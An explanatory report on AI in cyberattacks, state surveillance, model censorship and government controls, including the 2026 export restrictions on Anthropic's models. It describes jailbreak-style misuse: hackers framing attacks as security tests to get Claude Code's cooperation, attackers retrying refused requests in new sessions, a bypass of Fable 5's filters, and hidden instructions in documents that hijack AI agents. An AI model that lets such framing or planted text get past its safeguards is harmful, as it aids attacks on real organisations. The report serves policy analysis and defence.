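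Anthropic concluded from its own analysis that an attacker no longer has to be among the most skilled to carry out every stage of an attack. The most dangerous users stood out by the techniques they asked for, regardless of which Anthropic product they used. Anthropic expects this signal to fade as more criminals ask for the same techniques. The most dangerous attackers will then be those who build the best software for linking a model's answers into a longer attack. Monitoring would become harder because a provider sees only the requests that such software sends.

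These figures count the accounts that Anthropic caught, not successful break-ins.

### The rise in attacks since September 2026

On 22 September 2026, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that officials could see AI finding more flaws in software but had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. On 3 November, Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Martin (2026) noted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not seen attackers exploit more flaws.

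Three weeks later, the NCSC's blog post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November) described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. This may not contradict the earlier statement. If criminals use AI for break-ins they would otherwise have done by hand, AI-assisted attacks increase while the total stays the same. Two news reports on the post, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) and *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), give no figures for the rise, so its size is unclear.

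The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), published on 5 December, describes AI-assisted campaigns since at least October against targets in several critical infrastructure sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement. (A Trump administration order requires the term "super intelligence" for AI.) Skinner (2026) points out in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI did not identify the attackers or the American agencies they targeted. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

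In mid-November, just after the FBI warned about an AI hacking tool, outages hit Microsoft's services, American banks and air traffic. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence linking the outages to the tool.

### ARTEX and the models behind it

That tool, ARTEX, is an agentic framework, which is software that lets a model work through an attack step by step and try something else when a step fails. Such frameworks are also dual-use, since developers originally designed them for authorised security tests.

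JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints the FBI's alert of 13 November. Attackers had used ARTEX since at least August, and the FBI thought it let people with very little technical skill attack several targets at once. Some attacks went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In one campaign, criminals took personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

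The developer removed the ARTEX code from its public page in October, but other people had already copied and altered it, and a commercial version was on sale. Like the weights of an open model, the code was hard to withdraw once released. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet, though some may belong to legitimate testers.

A framework needs a model to work, and the three views on control differ over which models attackers should be able to reach. The NCSC says attackers combine the frameworks with cheap open models or with hosted models accessed through illegal resellers. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, which tracks dozens of groups that delegate decisions to AI, told a conference in November that attackers were using older models with weak safeguards. If a model refused a request, they could start a new session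 and try again. Johnson gives DeepSeek as an example of an open model that becomes a powerful hacking tool inside a good framework. Loui said that in an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the AI found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes, although the attacker's instructions were very basic.

| Evidence | What it counts | Kind of model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's banned accounts | 832 accounts in a year | Hosted |
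| NCSC's rise since September | Incidents reported by organisations, with no total in the press accounts | Open, or hosted and resold |
| CrowdStrike's tracking | Dozens of groups | Older models, including open ones |
| Attack in Argentina | One break-in | Not named |

The NCSC and CrowdStrike describe attackers who use open models in automated attacks. Kapoor and colleagues had not seen such attacks when they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low in early 2024. That risk could still be modest if the same attackers would otherwise buy resold access to a hosted model, although the model's provider can close the resold accounts.

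Supporters of non-proliferation can therefore cite these attacks as a harm of open release. But preventing them would have required restricting models years ago, because the attackers used old models that anyone can download. Restricting the newest models now could prevent only attacks that are impossible with the old ones.

### When shared knowledge helps defenders more

In 2020 Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked when publishing research does more to prevent harm than to cause it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* warns AI researchers not to assume that the habits of computer security will suit their field. Security researchers usually publish the flaws they find, because the software's maker can then fix them. Whether publication is wise elsewhere depends on several things:

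- whether attackers would have learned the same thing anyway;
- whether anyone can fix the weakness;
- how quickly and cheaply the fix reaches everyone who needs it;
- whether defenders or attackers act on the knowledge first.

The same questions apply to a model that finds flaws, since it gives the same knowledge to anyone who can use it.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. For more than a decade, it contained two flaws that, under certain conditions, let a stranger run code on someone else's server. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, explains that researchers found several worrying bugs in 2024, which went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. Earlier in 2026, a team called Calif developed working attacks with help from AI.

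Part of AI's contribution in the PHP case was to show that an old bug was dangerous. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that PHP's maintainers had known of the bug since 2024. OpenAI's claim that advanced AI found the problem before attackers did, reported in *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), therefore slightly overstates AI's role. AI's ability to show that old bugs are dangerous is still a serious change, because maintainers of other software have also put off repairing bugs that looked harmless.

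Once the maintainers knew of the danger, they could fix the flaws, and they spent months quietly getting the fixes to the largest web hosts. On 21 October, *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (The PHP Foundation, 2026) announced the fixes to everyone else. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that AI also helped defenders test the fixes, and that many website operators went offline that day as a precaution.

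Defenders mostly acted first, but not by much. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, four days before the public fix. Whittaker thinks a few skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaws independently. If they found the flaws themselves, secrecy will give defenders less time as more people get capable models.

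A public fix also helps attackers, who can compare the new code with the old to find the flaw. Mass activity began shortly after the release, and *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) reports that attempts reached the millions. Few seem to have worked. *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes "limited success", and SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reached a similar conclusion. But *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that hackers with links to China compromised 24 firewalls.

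Whittaker credits the early repairs at large hosts, but also luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Many smaller operators had not installed the fix by the end of October.

An example with invented numbers shows why the early repairs matter so much against automated attackers. Suppose 100,000 servers share a flaw. Large hosts fix 70,000 of them before anyone announces it, and at the end of each week the owners of the rest fix a tenth of those still vulnerable. A gang that breaks into 50 servers a week by hand gets 250 in five weeks. A gang with a tool that can break into 5,000 a week gets about 24,200 in the same time, or four-fifths of the 30,000 left unfixed. If owners repaired their servers twice as fast, the second gang would still get about 20,500. The 70,000 servers fixed in advance are safe from both gangs. The real attackers were far less successful than the second gang, but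 a flaw that was easier to exploit could bring them closer to its results.

The people who fix the flaws are also short of time. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and contractors who read every report and try to reproduce the problem before giving a verdict. Whittaker notes that the number of reports is rising while the number of contributors stays about the same. *PHP2Shell exposes cybersecurity's new AI paradox* (Sandle, 2026) concludes that finding flaws is becoming easier than fixing them, which also happened in Project Glasswing.

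### Why nobody can patch human trust

Defenders are in a much worse position against fraud, judging by Shevlane and Dafoe's questions. Criminals have always known that people trust a familiar voice, so nobody can keep this weakness secret, and no update can remove it. A public campaign can teach people to be suspicious, but it has to reach them one at a time, and some will forget or panic when a caller sounds like their own child. If everyone did learn to distrust such calls, they would distrust honest callers too.

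Defenders therefore have to put the control somewhere else, such as a bank's checks on unusual payments. Companies that use AI to read emails, invoices or customer requests can also acquire a new weakness, because criminals can hide instructions in these documents to trick the AI into acting for them. To limit this risk, the FBI similarly recommends that companies require a person's approval before any system that reads outside material makes payments or changes records.

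### Whether defence can be as automatic as attack

David Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the NCSC, argues in its post *One does not simply defend agentically* that AI will help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. His reason is that an attack either works or it doesn't, so attackers can automate the decision to stop or try again. Defenders get no such clear signal, since a week without incidents may mean that a measure worked or that nobody attacked.

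Mistakes also harm defenders more than attackers. An attacker whose attempt fails loses a few minutes, but a defender's faulty repair can shut down the system that the business depends on. Chismon therefore thinks a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. The November outages give his argument some support, because Johnson reports that widespread patching of flaws found by AI appears to have caused part of the disruption.

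The FBI, by contrast, wants companies to disable stolen passwords and isolate infected machines automatically, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards, because AI-assisted attacks move too fast for people to approve each response. Chismon's own guidance partly resolves this conflict by setting out five criteria for judging an automated action: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Suspending one employee's password is easy to reverse and affects one person, so a company can safely automate it. Rewriting the software that controls a power station fails almost all of these criteria. Defenders can therefore match attackers' speed more easily when containing a break-in than when repairing the flaw that allowed it.

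There are also reasons to expect defenders to do better over time. Horne said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than 1,000 in one month. Each fix protects everyone who installs it, while an attacker has to break into every target separately. Current frameworks are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that later ones may be stealthier. Rob Joyce, a former director of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does great damage but clears away the dry brush.

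Joyce and Chismon could both be right, since Chismon is talking about the near future. But organisations differ in how fast they repair their systems, and some will not get through the dangerous period. Large web hosts already receive fixes before the public does, while a small clinic may not know that it uses the affected software.

### Old weaknesses and basic precautions

The NCSC stresses that none of the weaknesses behind the autumn attacks were new, and that good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It also thinks the frameworks give a typical attacker no capability that was previously out of reach. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it likewise expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals. This fits what happened in the summer, when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into real systems during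 security tests. Martin reported in September that they mostly got in by basic means, such as using exposed passwords.

If the agency is right, controls at the point of harm would have worked against these attacks whichever model the criminals used, which is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's position. But many organisations don't have those controls. The NCSC complains in *Cyber chief* that years of "tech on the cheap" have left British organisations exposed. *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that operators of critical infrastructure need to invest a great deal more. Many of them got away with poor security because nobody had the time to look for their mistakes. An automated attacker can check thousands of organisations with little effort, and the NCSC says it can take minutes to find a forgotten password or key that might have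 gone unnoticed for years.

Defending a system well also takes more work than it used to. Companies often fix the most severe flaws first and leave minor ones for later. The FBI warns that AI-assisted attackers quickly combine several minor flaws to take control of a system, so this approach may leave them a way in. The FBI advises closing the gaps that lead directly to important systems, even if each one looks trivial.

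The claim that nothing is novel may not hold for long. On 1 December the NCSC published another post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. The models had to find their own way in because the testers had not planted a flaw. The NCSC now wants organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install fixes within hours.

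If open models stay four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking, criminals could download a model with this ability by about the middle of 2027. Patching known flaws would still stop many attacks, but not an attacker who finds a flaw the software's maker does not know about.

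## What authoritarian governments gain, and whether controls can bind them

An authoritarian government can train its own models, buy chips in bulk and pass laws that make its surveillance legal. Model refusals and account closures at least slow down gangs and terrorists, but they affect such a government only when it uses a model hosted by someone else. Much of the detailed evidence comes from those cases, because AI companies can see little beyond what happens on their own servers.

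### Surveillance with fewer people

Secret police have usually been able to collect more than they could read. During the Vietnam War, the US Army ran some 1,500 agents against civil rights and anti-war groups and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, or about 67 per agent. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a law institute in New York, cites the programme in Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* as a warning about military spying at home, and it also shows how much labour such spying used to take.

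According to Patel, older software linked records that shared an identifier, such as a phone number, and analysts had to sort the material into categories first. A language model can read unsorted reports and posts and infer things the writers never stated, including their politics. In one study she cites, AI agents matched accounts under false names to people's LinkedIn profiles. An official can also ask which people in the data hold a particular opinion.

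AI models will sometimes give wrong answers, and Patel notes that they tend to be overconfident. These errors matter less to a dictatorship than to a police force that must justify arrests in court, because punishing some of the wrong people can still frighten everyone else.

The best evidence that AI helps a government suppress protest comes from China's use of face recognition. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues compared local governments' purchases of the technology with records of protests. Governments bought more after local unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts later developed more new products and were more likely to export.

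In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, particularly in years of unrest. They found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States. The imports from China coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions, but this does not prove that the imports caused it. A government that has already decided on a crackdown would probably buy surveillance AI as part of it.

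AI is only one part of digital repression. Vesteinsson (2026), in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, reports Freedom House's finding that internet freedom fell for the 16th year in a row, so the decline began long before chatbots. Conditions worsened in 16 of the 38 countries assessed and improved in eight. The worst cases involved cruder methods. Iran killed thousands of protesters in January 2026 and later cut most of its population off from the internet for about 88 days. A government that can shut down the internet does not need advanced AI to monitor it, but a shutdown damages the economy, and surveillance lets a government avoid that damage.

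### Censorship built into the model

Alignment means making a model behave as its developers intend, for example by training it to refuse to explain how to build a bomb. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that alignment methods are dual-use, because a developer can also use them to train a model to refuse questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre.

A censor can intervene at three stages of a model's development and use. Removing text before training requires the most money and skill but has the deepest effect, since the model never learns the missing facts. Training a finished model to refuse certain subjects costs less, but someone with the weights can reverse it. Adding hidden instructions and filters to a running model is the cheapest method and the easiest to change.

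Chinese authorities have used the first two stages. Since August 2023, their rules have required AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values". According to press reports that Ball and Hackemann cite, the internet regulator makes developers prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must decline. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Researchers found that Western models also give censored answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, because so much of the available training text has passed through Chinese censorship.

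Ball and Hackemann ask for competition among models, better audits and public education, not an end to alignment research. Their argument would be stronger if they could show that censors depend on this research, since China filtered websites and search results for years without it. But censorship is harder to notice in a chatbot's smooth, slanted answer than in a blocked page.

Open weights make this kind of censorship easier to undo, because users can train away a Chinese model's political refusals like any others. But most people use chatbots without modifying them, and few could restore facts that the developer removed from the training data.

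### Pressure on exiles and foreign audiences

In February, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described a Chinese programme of "cyber special operations". OpenAI had banned a ChatGPT account linked to someone in Chinese law enforcement. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that the user tried to undermine support for Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi.

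The user also asked ChatGPT to edit reports on the work, which is how OpenAI learned so much about it. KEYT, a Californian television station, reports that the operation appeared to involve hundreds of people and thousands of fake accounts. According to the user, operators posed as US immigration officials to intimidate a dissident in the United States, and used forged US court documents to try to get another dissident's social media account closed. Taiwan News reports that the user also described hostile flyers left near critics' homes and the arrest of a young woman in China over a pro-Taiwan post.

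People did most of the intimidation in this case, and ChatGPT mainly helped with the paperwork. That help may still matter, because officials who write reports faster can pursue more exiles. But OpenAI's account does not show how much the operation would have achieved without AI.

A second report, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), covers two groups of accounts that the company banned by June. One group probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. Its members posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising electricity bills. They also asked ChatGPT to write insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident abroad, but it refused.

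The other group asked ChatGPT to design a system to monitor "key persons" on social media. ChatGPT gave general advice on storing data but none on collecting it. OpenAI also mentions an earlier request from Chinese government bodies for help with a proposal to track the travel of people labelled Uyghur-related and high-risk.

Few real people responded to the posts that OpenAI found. The tactic dates back to at least 2022, when a Chinese network used fake accounts to attack the rare-earths company Lynas over a planned plant in Texas. A year before the latest report, GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reported that OpenAI said it had disrupted ten malicious operations in three months, four of them probably Chinese. These counts depend on what OpenAI looks for and catches, so they cannot show whether such operations are becoming more common.

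OpenAI is also an interested party. It believes accounts connected to the second group spread false claims about a leak of ChatGPT data, and it presents its reports as a defence of "democratic AI". It admits it could not establish which institution those operators worked for.

OpenAI says the strategy behind the "cyber special operations" emphasises Chinese open-weight models that the operators run themselves, which no provider can cut off by closing accounts.

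### Hacking by states

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic said the hackers broke into a small number of the targets, and estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. They got the model to cooperate by presenting the attacks as legitimate security tests. The model sometimes invented results, which slowed the hackers down.

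China's government denies sponsoring hacking and says it opposes all cyberattacks. Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's attribution, because the company published little of the technical evidence behind it. Providers often rely on an account's behaviour over time. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), for example, describes an approach based on patterns of behaviour rather than single exchanges with a model. Investigators can use such patterns to link accounts to one another more easily than to identify the ministry that pays for them.

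A state already employs skilled hackers, so AI mainly lets it attack more targets with the same staff. If the hackers lose their account with an AI company, they are delayed for some time, but they can then switch to an open model whose hacking abilities are only months behind the best, or to a model built by a company in their own country.

### Chip controls and the rule on remote use

Chips are harder for a state to replace than accounts. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, though not consistently.

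| Date | US policy |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and controls on some model weights |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the rule |
| January 2026 | Officials begin to consider some chip sales to China case by case instead of presuming refusal |
| May 2026 | Officials state that Chinese companies' foreign branches also need licences |
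| November 2026 | A new rule covers remote use of chips and repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

The January change covered chips such as Nvidia's H200, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*. In May, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS (2026)) issued guidance to address a suspected gap in the controls. Quartz (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Chinese companies had obtained Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia.

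A company that cannot buy chips can still rent time on them in another country. The November rule is meant to stop this remote access from defeating the limits on physical shipments (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries.

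The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among linked data centres. The rule also applies if an operator starts serving such customers after buying the chips. Data centres that already served them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

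The rule adds licence requirements for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies. But it deletes the export category that the AI Diffusion Rule had created for model weights. American policy has therefore shifted further from controlling models to controlling chips.

The evidence that these limits slow Chinese developers is mostly indirect. The developers are short of chips, and a company with less computing power can train fewer large models. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a blog post by a data-centre contractor, claims that earlier controls widened the American lead in computing power but also pushed Chinese companies to look for alternatives.

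Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued in May 2025 that the controls encourage Chinese substitutes. He called the controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. Huang has a financial interest in selling chips to China, and the controls were supposed to cause some of that fall. Still, Chinese customers who cannot buy from Nvidia buy from Chinese chipmakers instead, giving them money and experience that will make later American controls less effective.

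Chinese developers have also kept up better than supporters of the controls might have hoped. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner note that Zhipu, which is on Washington's trade blacklist, produced what a US standards agency called the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. They point to state investment and subsidised computing, and Chinese companies have also used distillation. The controls may have slowed these companies without producing a large gap. The new rule is a fairer test because it closes a route the earlier ones left open. If it works, the time between major Chinese releases should lengthen during 2027.

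Even then, the effect on repression inside China would be small. Face recognition, propaganda and keyword filters need far less computing power than training a leading model, and China already has all of them. The rule on remote use also does not cover companies from repressive countries that are not under an American arms embargo.

### When those who hold the controls are the danger

Non-proliferation and vetted access both depend on governments and companies to decide who may use a dangerous capability. Many civil-liberties groups hold a fourth view, that the people making those decisions may misuse AI themselves. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), a Brennan Center brief from October, calls for safeguards that cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view as well as public releases. Testing before release does not cover a model that an agency uses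 in secret.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon illustrates the problem. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Patel recounts that the Pentagon wanted to allow "any lawful use", and moved to blacklist Anthropic from defence contracts when the company refused. Anthropic sued. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* reports that dozens of researchers from competitors OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court. By May 2026 the Pentagon had reached agreements with eight other companies.

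Few laws limit what the US government can do with AI, according to Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026). American agencies buy records of people's movements and browsing from commercial data brokers without a warrant. In one case, US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. The Spokesman-Review reports that Senator Ron Wyden asked Anthropic and three rivals whether they forbid government customers to analyse such data.

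The Pentagon's chief technology officer replied that law and policy already prohibit mass surveillance of Americans. In *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University also thought it "seems unlikely" that the Pentagon wanted Claude for this purpose, given the restrictions in US law. But the official assurance is much weaker than it sounds because, according to Patel, the government does not count purchased data as surveillance.

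There are also signs of trouble outside the military. Vesteinsson reports that federal officers extensively monitored online activists who organised against immigration agents in Minnesota. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, find that the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration agency have not met even minimal standards of openness about their use of AI.

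Governments can use rules against malicious AI to repress critics. The Mexican state of San Luis Potosí made it a crime to deliberately spread AI-generated disinformation. In May 2026 the authorities used the law to detain two journalists who had reported on a video accusing the governor of corruption. India now requires platforms to remove content within three hours of officials flagging it, and civil-society groups fear that the government will use this power against journalism and satire.

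Control over developers carries a similar risk. Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that the US government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and could threaten free speech. Ball and Hackemann describe pressure from the Trump administration to remove instructions about diversity from models. They add that a company's owner can also shape a model's answers without government involvement, and cite Elon Musk's changes to the political answers of his chatbot Grok. Secrecy makes such pressure harder to detect. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, describes a lawsuit to obtain the framework that the White House could use to review advanced models.

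Supporters of control can reply that courts and legislatures can correct an official who abuses a power, while nobody can recall a published model. American history partly supports them. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, Congress reformed the programme and later ended it. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain a week of someone's location records from a phone company. In June 2026 it extended this protection to much shorter periods.

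But the correction began with a leak, and agencies then bought much of the same information from brokers. A bill to stop these purchases passed the House of Representatives in 2024, but the Senate never took it up. The reply is even weaker for China or Iran, where no independent court could overrule the government.

Open release would not help people in those countries much either. Dissidents could use an uncensored model to find information or translate banned material, which is a real benefit. But the police could download the same model, and they also have cameras, phone records and the power of arrest. The danger from those in control is therefore a better argument for legal limits on what governments may do with AI than for publishing models that could help someone make a weapon.

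Such limits also need to outlast the government that adopts them. In a 2024 memorandum, President Biden set rules for the use of AI in national security, and President Trump rescinded them on 5 June 2026. Trump's new memorandum requires respect for civil liberties but does not explain how agencies should ensure it. A statute would be harder for a later president to cancel, because Congress would have to repeal it.

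## Whether governments can restrict access and release, and at what cost

In June 2026 the US government used export law to restrict two AI models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had explicitly limited the release of a leading model. Within five hours nobody could use either model. The government withdrew the restriction 18 days later.

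To judge this or any other control on access and release, it helps to ask which malicious actors it stops and for how long, who else loses access, and whether anyone can undo it if it proves mistaken.

### The executive order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Officials and the developer select those partners together.

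The president also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to confirm software flaws and coordinate repairs. The clearinghouse addresses the problem that slowed Project Glasswing, whose partners found flaws much faster than anyone fixed them.

The order states that nothing in its section on new models authorises a mandatory licence for releasing them. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different law to require one. A developer who read the order would not have expected this requirement, though the two actions may be legally compatible. The agencies also had not had time to build their test, so Anthropic had no official threshold to check its models against.

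### From a phone call to a worldwide shutdown

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 went to the public with filters that blocked most cyber work.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The next day, the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models.

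Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at 5:21 that afternoon. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

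US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". The licence requirement therefore covered foreigners living in America and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone.

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on nationality. Such controls might have let American users keep access. But a company would have to collect identity documents from millions of people, and a foreign spy could still borrow an American's account.

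### The government's reasons and Anthropic's answer

The Commerce Department did not publish the letter, so most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from officials speaking to reporters. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic's response to the warning. Officials also said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that another official called the controls "a last resort". A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call had contained no details and that the company never refused to fix anything.

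The administration also worried about China. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that officials had approved a list Anthropic gave them of 111 organisations that would receive Mythos, and that Anthropic later added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The NSA was reportedly pushing for export controls even before Fable 5 came out. But according to Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in the talks about Fable 5.

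The right remedy depends on which worry was decisive. A better filter can fix a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, but it doesn't address the risk of giving Mythos to an untrustworthy customer.

Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, known flaws. After more testing, the company reported that every model it tried could reproduce the most worrying result, a demonstration of how to exploit one flaw. The models tested included the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open Chinese model. If so, the reported bypass added almost no risk.

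Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse its decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) quotes the letter as saying that the decision had "taken the best models away from defenders". Katie Moussouris, who once advised on the Wassenaar export-control agreement, read a copy of the findings and concluded that the researchers had got Fable 5 to do ordinary defensive work. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* notes that Anthropic gave her that copy. She was not a wholly independent reviewer, because the company had brought her in to assess Amazon's concerns, but the other signatories made similar arguments.

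The government had a better argument than the one officials gave in public. Fable 5's filters were the main thing keeping ordinary users from Mythos 5's abilities, and outsiders had partly bypassed them within days. A harmless bypass is some evidence that a harmful one exists. But Anthropic had said at launch that it expected people to find bypasses, and it suspects that no developer can prevent them all. A government that withdrew every model with a minor bypass would have to withdraw every model, and Commerce left comparable models from other companies alone.

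Some observers thought Anthropic had invited the decision. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who said that a company that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. Others suspected a political motive, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Officials' complaints about the company's attitude do little to dispel that suspicion, because how quickly a company returns calls doesn't affect how dangerous its model is.

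### The partial release and the withdrawal

In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to organisations listed in an annex. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list included more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained fully restricted. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

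OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day, but only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process was not quite optimal.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. He attributed the decision to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong users (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick could restore the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

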